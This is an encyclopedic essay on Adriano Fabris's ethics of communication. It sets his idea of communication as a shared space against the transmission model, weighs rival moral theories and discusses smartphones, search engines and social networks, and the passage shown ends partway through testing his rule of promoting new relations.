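# Adriano Fabris on the ethics of communication, digital media and AI

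## An advertisement and a conversation: what Fabris means by communication

The ethics of communication is the branch of applied ethics that studies what good communication is, why it is good, and what could motivate people to practise it. It covers journalism, advertising, political campaigning, digital media and ordinary conversation. Adriano Fabris, a moral philosopher at the University of Pisa, has written on it since the early 2000s. His central claim is that people who communicate not only send information but also open a shared space, and that they are responsible for what becomes of it.

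Fabris became a researcher in philosophy at Pisa in 1984 and full professor of moral philosophy in 2001, according to the publisher's note on *Ethics of Information and Communication Technologies*. Fabris also teaches the ethics of communication there and directs the university's research centre on the subject, according to the Università di Pisa's profile *Adriano Fabris*. Fabris's main book on the subject, *Etica della comunicazione* ("Ethics of Communication"), came out in 2006, with a new edition in 2014. *TeorEtica* (2010) and *RelAzione* (2016) develop a general philosophy of relation, while *Etica delle nuove tecnologie* (2012) and *Ethics of Information and Communication Technologies* (2018) deal with computers, phones and robots. Fossa (2019), in *Recensione a "Etica per le tecnologie dell'informazione e della comunicazione"*, considers the writing on technology inseparable from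 the more theoretical books.

Fabris states the view compactly in *Kommunikationsethik*, a November 2014 lecture in Vallendar, Germany, and refers to *Etica della comunicazione* for the detail. In *La comunicazione e le sue sfide etiche*, a master's thesis at the University of Pavia, Benzoni (2024) quotes long passages of the book and argues with them. Cirelli's *Presentazione dei libri di testo*, notes for a university course that assigned the book, lists the book's topics, which range from Aristotle's ethics to journalism and online etiquette and include "communicating is not informing" and the criterion of utility.

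### The standard thesis

Fabris observes that textbooks of linguistics or semiotics (the study of signs) usually define communication near the start as transmitting a message, or some information, from a sender to a receiver. He calls this definition the standard thesis. Later refinements in the textbooks leave its structure unchanged.

Fabris traces the rise of the transmission view to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things that took shape after the Second World War. In a 2021 talk, *Per un'ecologia degli ambienti digitali*, Fabris linked this view to Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949). Shannon described how a transmitter turns a message into a signal, how the signal crosses a channel where noise can corrupt it, and how a receiver reconstructs the message. He could give exact answers about how much a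 channel can carry, and with what risk of error, because he left the meaning of the messages aside. In an essay in the same volume, Weaver suggested that the theory could also bear on whether the receiver understands a message and whether it changes the receiver's conduct as the sender wished. Benzoni follows the model into linguistics, where Roman Jakobson analysed speech into similar parts, and reports Fabris's view that the model became the dominant picture of every kind of human exchange.

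On the standard view of communication as transmission, people communicate well when they get the most result for the least effort and remove whatever causes delay, disturbance, redundancy or ambiguity. Fabris calls this an economic criterion and sees it as one more case of a "dictatorship of procedure" found throughout contemporary life. This description of effective transmission is a little unfair to engineers, who remove redundancy from a message to save capacity but then add some back in a controlled form so that the receiver can detect and repair errors. Fabris objects less to Shannon's mathematics than to the habit of judging talk between people by the same standard.

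If communication is judged by whether it gets the result the sender wanted, it runs one way. The receiver may answer, but the answer is treated as feedback that helps the sender adjust the next message. Cyberneticians cared a great deal about feedback, so "one way" here describes the purpose, which stays with the sender even though signals can travel in both directions. The listener becomes a target, and communication shrinks to information, since only what the sender can deliver counts. The channel, the code and the context become equipment, which a specialist can examine and improve apart from the experience of the people who are talking. Fabris ends the argument with a picture of society as a system with individuals as its components, where a good exchange is one in which the system works properly.

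An engineer can hold that Shannon's model describes a telephone line without drawing any conclusion about persons. The consequences follow only for someone who thinks communicating well is nothing more than communicating effectively, which is the view Fabris argues against. Someone who holds that view has no ground for objecting to a message that has its intended effect. Fabris thinks many people already sense this problem. They feel uneasy about their place in global communication and want to know whether they are anything more than targets. They also want to protect their own freedom, which may, paradoxically, mean refusing to communicate and switching off the television or the computer.

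### Informing and communicating

According to Fabris, the standard thesis rests on a confusion between informing and communicating. To inform is to transmit content, and all communication includes some of that. But when people communicate, they also take part in something together, and a bond develops between them that goes beyond the exchange of information. Communities, small and large, form this way.

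Others have drawn the distinction too. Dominique Wolton, a French sociologist whom Fabris cites, titled a 2009 book *Informer n'est pas communiquer* ("To Inform Is Not to Communicate"). As Benzoni recalls, the psychologist Paul Watzlawick and colleagues had argued in 1967 that every message has a content and a relationship aspect, which indicates how the hearer should take the content. Fabris's own account centres on the speakers' responsibility for the relationship they set up.

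Fabris's first evidence is the word "communication" itself. Most European languages take it from the Latin *communicatio*, which Fabris explains as giving others a share in what one has. The verb *communico* meant to put something at the community's disposal, or to create a common space, and is related to *communis* (common) and *communitas* (community). Fabris also sees in it *munus*, a gift. The German *Mitteilung* has a different root but a related meaning, since *teilen* means to share. Fabris uses this history to recover a picture of communication in which nobody is a target. Whether a word's history can oblige anyone to do anything is a separate question.

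On that view, to communicate is to open a common space of relation between speakers. Fabris is explicit that "space" is a metaphor for a context that people come to share through communicating and in which they then deal with one another. Fabris later extends the metaphor to digital environments. Messages still travel from senders to receivers, but anyone who sends one also opens or maintains a relation, which the sender–receiver scheme leaves out.

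The people in the shared space remain different from one another. Fabris argues that relations exist only between those who differ, so a bond that erased their differences would leave nobody to talk to. The space therefore allows a good deal of disagreement, though differences pushed to the point of discord would break the bond. The space is also fragile because language, as Benzoni reports Fabris describing it in *Etica della comunicazione*, connects speakers but can equally keep them apart. Misunderstanding is always possible, and speakers have to choose understanding and work for it. Fabris locates their responsibility in this choice, which no rule or procedure can make for them.

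Fabris also makes a more ambitious claim, that the wider idea of communication underlies the standard thesis too. He seems to think that informing people also requires the bond. When a station announcer reports a change of platform, passengers learn something only if they share a language with the announcer and trust the railway to know where its trains are. If that is right, the theorists of transmission described one part of communication and mistook it for the whole.

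### One case, seen both ways

For Fabris, advertising is the standard thesis put into everyday practice. In an invented example, a chain of hearing-aid shops wants people over sixty-five to book a free hearing test. Its marketing staff write three versions of an advertisement, show each to a sample of readers, and keep the one that brings in the most bookings per euro. A line about missing a grandchild's first words does better than a plain description of the test. The staff then show that version to people whose browsing suggests that they have grandchildren. In the same week, a woman drives to her father's house to persuade him to take the test.

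If good communication means getting the most effect for the least effort, the advertisement is a model of it. The message is clear, the channel is cheap, and the staff can state the result as a number. They have also paid close attention to their audience, but only to serve an aim they had already fixed. What readers think or answer could change the wording of the next version, but not that aim. The conversation does badly by this measure because it takes two hours and wanders. The father says that he hears perfectly well and that the trouble is the way the family talk over him at lunch, a complaint that counts as noise if the conversation is treated as the transmission of the message "get your hearing tested".

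If communication is the opening of a shared space, the father's complaint is a contribution, because he has brought something of his own that his daughter has to respond to. She came to deliver a message and may leave having promised that Sunday lunch will go differently. He may or may not book the test. Neither could have decided the outcome in advance, and each is responsible for whether the other had room to speak. Sitting face to face does not guarantee such an exchange. If she had only recited the line about the grandchildren and waited for it to work, she would have been advertising to him.

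The advertisement also looks different if every transmitted message opens some relation. The company has then entered into a relation with its readers, in which it speaks to them about a fear and asks for their trust but gives them no way to reply. A defender of advertising can answer that nobody expects a conversation from a poster, and that a truthful notice of a free test helps people. Fabris can agree, since informing is a legitimate part of communicating. The winning line is harder to defend, because the staff chose it for stirring guilt most reliably. If they are responsible for their relation with readers, they have a reason to drop the line that the booking figures don't give them.

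The case also exposes an ambiguity in Fabris's idea. If every act of communication opens a shared space, then even the most manipulative advertisement opens one, and the idea alone cannot separate good communication from bad. If only good communication opens one, then much of what people call communication is something else. Benzoni, who describes Fabris's conception as moralised, accepts the second result and holds that a speaker who gives up the shared space for the sake of utility has stopped communicating. In the passages Benzoni quotes, Fabris more carefully calls the shared space a possibility that speakers can take up case by case. On this reading, the marketing staff were communicating but left most of that possibility unused. This version seems stronger because it explains how people can communicate badly and still be at fault as communicators.

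### A critique of communicative reason

According to Fabris, people usually try to improve communication in one of two ways. A profession writes a code of conduct for its members, which Fabris calls its deontology, or philosophers work out general criteria for communicating well. Fabris adds a task that both can easily skip, which is to critique the picture of communication that everyone takes for granted. Fabris calls this a "critique of communicative reason", a phrase that echoes Kant. The critic steps back from everyday communication, identifies the assumption that defines "good" communication, and asks whether another assumption is available. For the standard thesis, that assumption is utility. Stepping back should help people see how many different things they do when they communicate, and choose better in a particular case.

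The phrase can mislead readers of Jürgen Habermas, who uses "communicative reason" to mean reasoning that aims at mutual understanding, as opposed to reasoning that calculates means to an end. Fabris is criticising how people ordinarily reason about communication today, which is close to Habermas's second kind.

Fabris accepts that the economic criterion suits computing and telecommunications. A network designer wants messages to arrive complete, quickly and at low cost, and can achieve this without knowing who is talking or why. Fossa, summarising the 2018 book, explains that the criterion fits so closely because engineers conceived digital technologies in a theoretical language that makes communication measurable, reproducible and easy to break into parts. The shared and lived context of human talk is hard to state in that language, so it is easy to overlook.

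Fabris objects when people apply the measure of efficiency to the persons at either end of a cable as well as to the cable itself. Adopting the standard thesis for human communication, Fabris holds, changes "simply everything" in social experience. Fabris supports this strong claim only with conceptual argument, not with studies of how people who hold the thesis treat one another. Its persuasiveness therefore depends largely on whether readers recognise, in their own conversations, something that the scheme of sender and receiver leaves out. Efficiency is still valuable between people. For example, someone calling an ambulance and the dispatcher who answers both want a short, unambiguous exchange.

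Fabris hopes the wider concept will provide better motives for communicating well. If utility is the only measure, the reason to communicate well is that it is useful, and Fabris wants reasons that still hold when it is not.

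## Why communicate well? Four answers and Fabris's own

In an argument first published in 2004, Fabris finds it too easy to explain the demand for an ethics of communication by pointing to bad behaviour, as people usually do. In the usual explanation, broadcasters treat viewers only as an audience for advertisements, owners use news outlets as weapons, and the public wants somebody to set limits. Fabris objects that such complaints turn into powerless moralising, and that the people making them assume an idea of ethics they have not defended. The accused do follow principles, since they pursue the advantage of one party or the efficiency of the whole system. An ethics of communication has to explain what is wrong with those principles and which others are better.

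Fabris is most troubled that nobody chose them. An editor who picks headlines by counting clicks will blame the market, the advertiser will blame the readers, and the readers will say that they click on what they are given. All of them adapt to a process driven by the standard thesis and a consumer economy. Fabris calls this irresponsibility, and traces people's unease about the media to their suspicion that they may no longer be moral agents when they communicate. The diagnosis can't be completely right, because an ethics of communication would then have nobody to address. Fabris needs a principle that people can still adopt as their own, and a reason for them to adopt it.

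### Human nature and dialogue

Philosophers have mostly looked for that principle in human nature, dialogue, context or utility. Those who start from human nature hold that good communication expresses what human beings are. Aristotle defined the human being as the animal that has *logos*, meaning speech or reason, so on this view a use of speech that works against that nature is wrong. Fabris replies that philosophers have described human nature in many incompatible ways. Also, because Aristotle's definition already includes speech, anyone who calls a way of speaking "unnatural" is judging it by an idea of speech assumed from the start.

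Fabris then poses a dilemma for the appeal to human nature. If communicating is one property of a nature fixed in advance, it is a fact about people, yet in practice they may or may not manage to communicate. If communicating is human nature itself, the appeal to nature becomes an appeal to dialogue, because that nature is no longer fixed and depends on what people do with one another.

Dialogue is the model closest to Fabris's own. It creates a common space, and it requires each party to accept beforehand that the other may have good reasons and to be ready to change position. Fabris thinks that Plato's Socrates often fails to meet these requirements, because he enters the discussion certain that it will confirm his ideas. But why should anyone enter into dialogue rather than try to impose their convictions? Martin Buber, the Jewish philosopher best known for his writing on dialogue, held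 that human beings are dialogical by nature and that religion and education can recover this nature where people have lost it. For Fabris, this explains at most why people might be disposed to dialogue, and gives no reason to someone who would rather not engage in it. It also brings back all the difficulties of appealing to human nature.

### The politician and the polls

Contextual relativists hold that principles of conduct change from one setting to another. On this view, a good speaker attends above all to the circumstances, especially what the audience is like and expects. Fabris sees the result in the political use of opinion polls, where what politicians say merges with what voters expect to hear.

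Suppose a candidate for mayor wants to close the main street to cars, and a poll finds most shopkeepers against it. When meeting them, the candidate could start with deliveries and parking, leave the air-quality figures for the parents' association, and admit that trade may suffer during the works. Or the candidate could read the poll and announce that the street will stay open to cars. Both speeches take account of the audience, but in the first the candidate adapts how to keep to a principle, such as giving voters an honest account of the plans, while in the second the candidate treats the audience's opinion as the principle.

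Fabris denies that a principle applied in a context must derive from that context. A doctor adjusts the dose to the patient's weight, but the aim of curing the patient does not come from the weight. Similarly, honesty takes different forms with different audiences, but its authority does not come from any of them. Fabris does accept one point from relativism, that there are no further rules for applying the rules, so speakers have to judge each case themselves.

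This defeats one argument for relativism, but a careful relativist can use another. Benzoni notes that some cultures regard very direct speech as ethical while others find an indirect approach more respectful. A relativist can argue that no neutral standard settles disagreements like this one, and Fabris's point about application does not answer that argument. A further objection, not taken from any of these writers, is that following the polls can itself be a matter of principle. A candidate may sincerely believe that a mayor should carry out the voters' wishes. Fabris's criticism fits better when a candidate has just taken a position from a table of poll results and presents it as a personal conviction.

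### What utilitarians can reply

Utilitarians judge communication by its consequences for an individual, a group or society. Fabris asks why utility should be the measure when people, especially in families, often give without calculating. He suspects that utilitarians assume, without saying so, that human beings pursue their own advantage, in which case their answer would also rest on a view of human nature.

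The objection conflates utility with self-interest. Classical utilitarians asked people to count everybody's welfare equally, which can demand a great deal of uncalculating generosity. Fabris's suspicion has some force against John Stuart Mill, who argued that happiness is desirable because people in fact desire it. It has less force against Henry Sidgwick, who appealed to a moral principle rather than a description of human nature. His principle, which may be mistaken, was that from an impartial standpoint one person's good matters no more than another's.

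Utilitarians can also explain why people should seldom calculate utility when they speak. Mill wrote that even small departures from the truth weaken people's trust in one another's word, on which much of social well-being depends. Benzoni explains that two-level utilitarians use utility to justify conduct, not to make every decision. Someone who weighed the benefits of honesty before each sentence would often miscalculate, and friends would soon notice. Benzoni grants that utility may favour communication that brings people together, but objects that a utilitarian will sacrifice the sharing whenever it stops being useful.

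Sometimes it seems right to shut someone out of the shared space of communication. In *Etiche delle comunicazioni*, Volli (2018) recalls how Kant and Benjamin Constant disagreed over a murderer who asks a witness where the victim is hiding. Kant held that the witness must not lie, and Constant answered that an absolute duty of truthfulness would make society impossible. Volli, a semiotician at Turin, sides with Constant. He concludes that because people communicate for so many different ends, there can be no single ethics of communication, only explicit claims and consistent judgements. Fabris relies on a choice in each case, so he can allow the witness to shut the murderer out, but he doesn't explain why this is the right choice.

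### Knowing a principle and following it

Professions give a more practical answer by writing their duties down. Italian journalists adopted a charter of duties in 1993, and the public broadcaster RAI issued its own in 1995. Fabris considers such codes important but finds that few people know them and fewer obey them, partly because the penalties are weak or missing. Tougher penalties would not remove the main difficulty, which is that a code is a legal instrument for handling a moral problem, so a journalist can learn from it what the profession forbids and still not care.

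A philosophical theory can add a justification, but people may know that a principle is valid and still not follow it. Fabris credits the Jewish and Christian traditions with recognizing this gap between knowing and willing. Those traditions addressed it with an unconditional obligation backed by religion, but Fabris thinks this can no longer work in a secular society. Habermas (1998) makes a similar concession about discourse ethics, the theory that grounds moral norms in argument between equals. He holds that once moral practice is no longer tied to the hope of salvation, moral knowledge becomes detached from moral motivation.

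For Fabris, the missing element is involvement, a principle's power to engage people so that they act on it. In *Risposte ai miei critici* ("Replies to My Critics"), Fabris (2021) distinguishes involvement from obedience and rational persuasion. People who obey blindly will eventually want to free themselves, and desires and emotions will work against a principle supported only by arguments.

### Apel and the norms of argument

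Karl-Otto Apel, the German philosopher who developed discourse ethics alongside Habermas, looked for moral norms in speech itself. An interview in l'Unità (1993) illustrates this with the example of natural scientists. They have to set values aside when they study their objects, but they cannot do so when they deal with one another, because science is possible only if the scientific community keeps to at least a minimal ethics.

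Apel (1999), in *Etica del discorso come etica della responsabilità*, extends this to all serious argument. Kant started from "I think", but Apel doubts that a solitary thinker can be the source of a law about relations between persons, so he starts from "I argue". People who argue for a claim, even alone, present it as one that others could accept. They appeal to an unlimited community whose members settle questions by reasons alone. No such community exists, but arguing makes sense only if people anticipate it. In anticipating it, they have "always already" recognised that everyone in the discussion has an equal right to speak, that they owe one another support in looking for a solution, and that they share responsibility for finding it. Apel concludes from this that all other norms are valid only if everyone affected could agree to them.

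A sceptic who argues against these norms commits what philosophers call a performative self-contradiction. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* defines this as an inconsistency between what a speaker claims and something the speaker must presuppose for the claim to count as a claim. For example, a person who argues that nobody's objections deserve a hearing is asking others to hear and weigh that opinion. Apel adds that nothing can be known about a sceptic who does not argue.

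Fabris adopts much of Apel's account but finds it ambiguous. If the norms apply automatically whenever people speak, people have nothing to choose and so no responsibility. Apel would also have moved from a fact about speech to a duty without explaining how. If people have to choose to apply the norms, Apel has not said why they should. Apel combines the two ideas by saying that everyone who argues has already recognised the norms and also recognises them freely. Fabris thinks the deeper problem is that Apel presents the norms as facts, and a bare fact cannot motivate people to act because it has no meaning for them.

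Other critics have worried more about the ideal community. Enrique Dussel found it hard to get from the ideal community to actual situations, though Fabris considers this difficulty less serious. Marzocchi (2019), who has translated Apel into Italian, thinks that separating the real community from the ideal one partly obscures what is valuable in the turn to language. Marzocchi would rather make room for the creativity and plurality of institutions.

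Apel has a good answer to the charge that responsibility disappears, because recognising a norm is different from obeying it. A tenant who signs a lease has recognised a duty to pay the rent but may still not pay. Apel says real discussions should come as close as possible to universal agreement, which would be pointless advice if speakers reached it automatically. If someone asks why they should choose the norms, Apel can reply that anyone who asks this seriously is asking for reasons, and is therefore already arguing.

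The reply works for people who want a justification. But Apel assumes that they want to settle the question and aren't using the discussion for their own ends. He separates such discussions from negotiations, in which people get their way with offers and threats. A manipulator can take part in a discussion without wanting to settle it by reasons, and Fabris is right that Apel has not given that person a motive to communicate well.

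### Sharing as a choice

Fabris keeps Apel's idea that speech has a moral side, but denies that speakers commit themselves to it just by speaking. Communication as shared space is one possibility among others, and people have to choose it and put it into practice. He thinks this view doesn't rely on a fixed human nature and leaves speakers responsible for what they do.

Language permits more than one choice because it is the "organ and obstacle" of communication. Fabris values even the obstacle, because the distance that words leave between speakers lets each contribute something of their own and makes room for respect and care. If understanding were automatic, nobody would need to listen. Fabris also infers that domination cannot be the whole point of speech, since speech requires another person who remains distinct from the speaker.

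Fabris applies the same thought to universal principles. The worry is that if some people set these principles in advance, those who don't fit them will lose their right to speak. Fabris therefore prefers to call principles universalisable. Speakers act on the principles they already have and offer them to others, who may come to share them. Suppose one colleague grew up with blunt criticism and another with hints. After some friction, they might settle on criticising plainly but in private, a rule that neither started with and that a third colleague could adopt. Fabris later turns this openness to new partners into a rule of promoting new relations.

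One difficulty, which does not come from Fabris's critics, is that such an exchange already depends on a principle. The two colleagues can revise each other's habits only if both may speak and both have to listen. If that condition is also open to revision, the stronger colleague could abolish it. If it is not open to revision, Fabris has kept something very like Apel's equal right to speak, which holds before any exchange begins.

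Fabris's reason for choosing sharing is that speaking can draw different people into a meaning they discover they have in common. Fabris thinks this experience can engage them in a way that an explanation cannot. In a later passage that Benzoni quotes, Fabris adds that the bond between speakers protects oneself and the other person, and keeps open a space in which everyone has the right to speak.

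The etymology does little to justify the choice. Fabris uses the Latin *communicatio* to bring out a central meaning of communicating, then asks people to live up to it. But "candidate" comes from the Latin for someone dressed in white, and nobody thinks candidates have a duty to wear white. A word's history can remind people of a possibility they have neglected, but it can't show that they ought to take it up. Fabris objected that defenders of human nature measure speech against an idea of speech they have already assumed, and the same objection applies to an "original" meaning of communication. Benzoni, who is sympathetic to Fabris, acknowledges that everything depends on accepting the definition. The principles Fabris draws from it don't hold for someone who rejects it.

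### The speaker who prefers to manipulate

Suppose the candidate for mayor has an adviser who enjoys steering voters and does not want to share anything with them. Fabris can tell the adviser that the messages work only because voters think they are sincere, so the adviser depends on a trust that other people maintain. He can add that the adviser chose to do this and is responsible for it, and that people learn little from those they treat as targets. The adviser can agree with all this and say that winning matters more. Fabris then faces the question he asked Buber, which is why anyone should prefer dialogue to imposing their convictions.

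Involvement alone can't answer it, because a rally may involve a crowd more deeply than any conversation. Fabris could say that involvement counts only when everyone can contribute, but then the reason to prefer conversation would be fairness between the speakers, which needs its own defence. This objection doesn't come from Fabris's critics either. One of them, Flavia Monceri, holds that every activity is an exercise of power, which is closer to the adviser's outlook. Fabris replies that if this were so, nobody would have grounds to complain when others impose their views, and that a person can propose a view without imposing it. The reply should trouble an adviser who resents being manipulated, but not one who accepts it as normal.

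Fabris's later work contains a more formal argument, the "elenchos of freedom". An elenchos, in the sense Fabris takes from Aristotle, is a refutation in which people reaffirm something by denying it. People who deny that human beings can choose are choosing to deny it. Carlo Chiurco objects that only thinking can refute itself in this way, because only thinking can grasp itself as what it is. Fabris answers that action in general also turns back on the person acting, and so can contradict itself. Even if Fabris is right, the argument proves only that the adviser is free and therefore answerable, and a free person can still choose to manipulate.

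Chiurco (2021), in *L'esistere preso sul serio. Riflessioni su "Etica e ambiguità" di Adriano Fabris*, also complains that Fabris uses "relation" both for the way things are connected and for the way people should treat one another. This matters here because the adviser, too, is connected to the voters. Fabris concedes that connection alone does not determine how people should act, since evil also spreads from one person to another. He maintains that the interdependence visible in physics and in the climate crisis gives people good reasons to act relationally, but that these reasons motivate only those who choose to act on them. He admits that this is a circle, in which theory and ethics support each other, and compares it to free climbing, where the climber relies on the holds in the rock but can never rest on one for long. The comparison suits people who already want to communicate well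 and are looking for reasons to continue, but it gives the adviser no reason to start.

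## Smartphones, search engines and social networks

Fabris's argument so far has concerned speakers who can choose how to treat one another. Digital devices complicate that choice because systems now select, send and store much of what people say without anyone deciding each step. In *Basic Concepts*, the first chapter of *Ethics of Information and Communication Technologies*, Fabris and Neri (2018) distinguish technique, which extends a human action with a tool, from technology, a system of devices that respond to their surroundings and carry out procedures largely without human action.

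According to Fossa, Fabris rejects the idea that technology simply continues technique. Fabris illustrates technique with the opening of Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where an ape discovers that a bone can be a weapon. The film then cuts from the bone to a spacecraft, which suggests that technology is a continuation of technique. But a bone does nothing until someone swings it, whereas the parts of a technological system work together towards a goal, and a more efficient system needs less supervision. Fossa's examples include the mechanical clock, the assembly-line factory and the self-driving car. If a clock counts as such a system, technology differs from technique only in degree and is much older than computers.

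The same difference appears in reading. Someone reading a printed book decides what to read next and leaves no record of it, while an online reader receives suggestions and produces data with each click. The reader can hardly control how the system uses that data.

### Communication as an environment

Fabris concludes that communication is now something people live in as well as something they do. In the 2021 talk on digital environments, Fabris grants that people have always opened worlds by communicating, as novelists, film directors and game designers do, but argues that devices now open them globally and continuously, and also exchange data with one another when no human is speaking. Fabris calls the result the "infosphere", an environment made of environments. The word dates from the early 1970s, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi revived it, by analogy with the biosphere, for the environment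 of data in which people live. In *Digital Culture, the Anthropological Dimension and the Educational Problem*, Fabris (2020) gives the example of posting to a WhatsApp group, which means both using a phone and inhabiting a context added to one's daily life.

In Fabris's earlier account, speakers open a shared space by choosing to share, but a digital environment usually exists before its users arrive, and a company has already set its rules. Fabris responds by widening responsibility. The Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica quotes a passage from the 2018 book in which people are responsible even for an environment that does not depend on them and that they do not fully control. That is a lot to ask of someone who only uses a platform to message family. The claim is more plausible if responsibility grows with a person's power to change the environment, so that a platform's designers have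 more of it than its users.

Fabris divides the moral questions into two groups. The ethics of ICTs (information and communication technologies) examines how the technologies act, what values they carry and how they change society. It covers, for example, the disadvantage to families without a good connection or the right skills when a town lets parents enrol children in nursery only through a website. The ethics in ICTs guides people's conduct inside the environments, such as when a parent wonders whether to forward a private message to the class chat. Fabris (2015) had already drawn this distinction for the internet in *Ethical Issues in Internet Communication*. In *Spazio, ambienti, nuove forme di vita. per un'etica dell'abitare nei mondi tecnologici*, Fabris (2024) also offers guidance on relating the environments to one another.

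Festa, in *Digichiacchiere. Mitologie e filosofie dell'universo digitale*, doubts that ethics in digital environments is anything new. Festa argues that an online chat among neighbours raises the same moral questions as a residents' meeting, so everyday ethics already covers it. Festa finds the ethics of the environments themselves more interesting, but thinks that Fabris barely discusses it and that it is really a matter of politics, since public bodies make the rules.

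Festa is right that nobody needs a new principle to know they should keep a confidence. But keeping one takes more care when a careless tap can send it to thirty families, who can all save it. Fabris's own argument against relativism allows for this kind of adjustment. A group chat also raises the question of how to take part while having dinner with a friend, which a residents' meeting does not.

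### The smartphone

Fabris uses the term "dislocation" for the condition of people with smartphones, who exist in a physical and a virtual dimension at once and tend to give priority to the virtual one. Fossa describes two consequences. First, people lose immediacy, because the phone that connects them to distant others also filters what is around them. They relate even to themselves through selfies and profiles. Second, their sense of time and space changes. They become impatient, and the demands of both places pile up, with neither set reduced to allow for the other.

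Fabris distinguishes interaction from integration in passages from the 2018 book quoted in *L'éthique à l'épreuve du numérique* (Agostini-Marchese, 2018). Two things interact when they affect each other but remain separate. They are integrated when they share features that neither can work without, or when one can work only if the other does. A traveller interacts with a ticket machine and then walks away, but is integrated with a phone if they cannot find the hotel, pay for it or ring home without it. Fabris therefore advises people to decide which demands come first and to keep the freedom to suspend the connection and enjoy the people around them, rather than to give up their phones.

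Agostini-Marchese objects that Fabris relies on a "metaphysics of presence", the belief that a face-to-face conversation is more real than one through a device. Because of this belief, Fabris returns to a sharp opposition between human and machine, just after the idea of integration had made that opposition hard to maintain. Agostini-Marchese adds that, according to sociological research, physical and mediated relationships coexist and strengthen each other.

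Fabris's own view of language supports the objection. If words both enable and obstruct communication, and the distance they leave is valuable, then no conversation was ever immediate, and losing immediacy cannot be a harm in itself. The 2020 essay makes the more modest claim that people kept their relationships going online during the first months of the pandemic but soon noticed that these were not the same as relationships in person.

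That is enough to support the practical advice. Suppose a man is having dinner with a friend when his sister, who is waiting for biopsy results, sends him a message. If physical presence always came first, he would have to ignore her. A better rule ranks the two relationships by what the people in them need at that moment, so he can read the message, tell his friend why, and leave the football scores until later.

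### The search engine

A search engine has to select and order its results. Fabris warns against taking them for a neutral report of what is on the internet, a mistake users can easily make. La Civiltà Cattolica explains that digital devices seem objective but follow rules and values that engineers have built in, and these determine what comes first. For example, someone who searches for "knee pain" might find a private clinic first, then a shop selling braces, and a hospital's free exercise sheet only on the second page. Every result may be accurate, but this order encourages the person to spend money.

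Fabris wants users to learn how search engines work and to treat the results critically, as a partial selection. This advice is sensible but limited, because users who know that the results are partial still don't know what is missing. They can try another search engine or look at the second page, but they cannot inspect how the results are ranked. An engine without a ranking wouldn't help them either, since even alphabetical order favours some results over others.

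The more serious fault is a criterion that users can neither see nor contest. Correcting it is mostly up to designers and lawmakers, so Festa's word "politics" seems right here. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, for instance, requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommendation system, at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user.

### The social network

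Fabris has tried out social networks as well as criticising them. In *Twitter et la philosophie*, he draws on two experiments in doing philosophy on Twitter, in messages of at most 140 characters, and asks whether relations conducted this way expand or narrow what people can express. He thinks the danger is treating the medium as a neutral instrument and overlooking how users adapt to it.

In *Etica dei social network*, Fabris (2019) looks at this adaptation in detail. He contrasts Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where members of a group exchange material as equals, with Twitter, where followers can answer the sender but not contact one another. The description of Twitter is inaccurate, since followers could read and answer each other's public replies. But his main criticism applies to all four platforms. Anyone with access can give an opinion on anything, whatever their preparation, and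 a few likes are enough to make it seem authoritative. Because everyone has equal access, people come to believe that all opinions are equally well founded. They stop asking for arguments and accept news because it agrees with what they already think.

Fabris defines communication by sharing, but he also distinguishes sharing from participating. On a platform, people often "share" an opinion by passing it on or clicking "like". To participate, they would have to compare opinions, argue for them and choose the best, as citizens of a democracy should. Fabris warns that democracy weakens if people mistake an instant preference for a considered decision.

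Fabris links this to the "filter bubble", Eli Pariser's term for a situation in which people receive only information that interests them and confirms their opinions. Fossa reports that in the 2018 book Fabris extends the worry to whole communities, which become opposing bubbles and stop provoking critical thought. The 2019 essay gives no figures on how common such bubbles are, and the worry about individuals calls for a different remedy from the worry about communities. A supporter of one party may see the other party's posts every day because friends pass them on to mock them. More varied information would not help that person much, since the friends have already decided how to interpret it.

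Fabris also worries about privacy. The identity that users build through their posts is fragile because it depends on other people's continual recognition. This fragility helps explain why cyberbullying does so much damage, especially to the young. Users also give up personal data and control over their posts by accepting pages of conditions they have not read. He thinks these conditions protect the company more than the community.

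Fabris recommends both collective and individual action. Users can jointly press for rules that bind every platform, ideally under a global authority. He praises the European Commission and the Italian privacy regulator, but in 2019 he thought effective results were still a long way off. Individuals can practise prudence, an ancient virtue that he wants schools to teach again. For example, a prudent fifteen-year-old who wants to post about a quarrel with her mother would weigh the support she might get against what the post would reveal about them both.

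Fabris thinks prudent users also keep part of their lives private, because people can relate to one another only if they remain different. In his view, people who confuse themselves with their online image will eventually have nothing left to say, online or offline.

### Two errors about the virtual

In the 2014 lecture, Fabris identifies two errors behind these harms. One is to assume that whatever technology offers is good. People who assume this see no need to judge a new possibility before using it, and they may come to value nothing beyond the screen. The other error is to treat relations as interchangeable. Fabris remarks that social networks give people more relations but not more intense or more human ones. He cites no study for this claim, and it is too sweeping, since a deaf teenager in a small town may make her closest friends among signers she meets online.

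According to Fossa, the 2018 book describes a related error, the belief that online events have no connection with real life and can always be undone. Someone who insults a stranger and then opens a new account behaves as if this were true. In the 2020 essay, Fabris calls the general attitude "indifference", by which he means that people first stop seeing the differences between things and then stop caring about them.

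Against both errors, Fabris insists on the ability to leave the virtual environment. People who can leave can compare it with the rest of their experience, and so judge both the environment and their own conduct in it. Not everyone has this freedom. For example, a courier who receives shifts through an app cannot switch it off for a week to reflect. Leaving also conflicts with Fabris's general rule of promoting relations, because it interrupts them, at least for a time.

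### The rule to promote new relations

In the 2021 talk, Fabris states the rule as an imperative to promote ever new relations, and to enlarge and extend them rather than block them. Both people and machines act in digital environments, so he argues that theories based on human nature, virtue or utility fit these environments badly, because they are designed to guide human action. He therefore looks for something that all action has in common, and finds it in the structure of action, since to act is always to set up relations. A good relation "affirms itself" as a relation, which for Fabris means that it gives rise to others, so agents should let relations multiply. The rule also permits them to block actions that violate it.

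Fabris dismisses utilitarianism too quickly here. Utilitarians can weigh the consequences of an action whether a person or a machine performed it. But the rule may still be good, and a simple case can test it.

Suppose the designers of a social network measure success by the number of new contacts each user makes. Their feed suggests twenty strangers a day and promotes posts that attract replies from people who have never spoken. This feed satisfies a literal reading of the rule because it creates new relations, extends the network and blocks nobody. A user who ignores the suggestions to spend the evening with an old friend seems to be doing less well.

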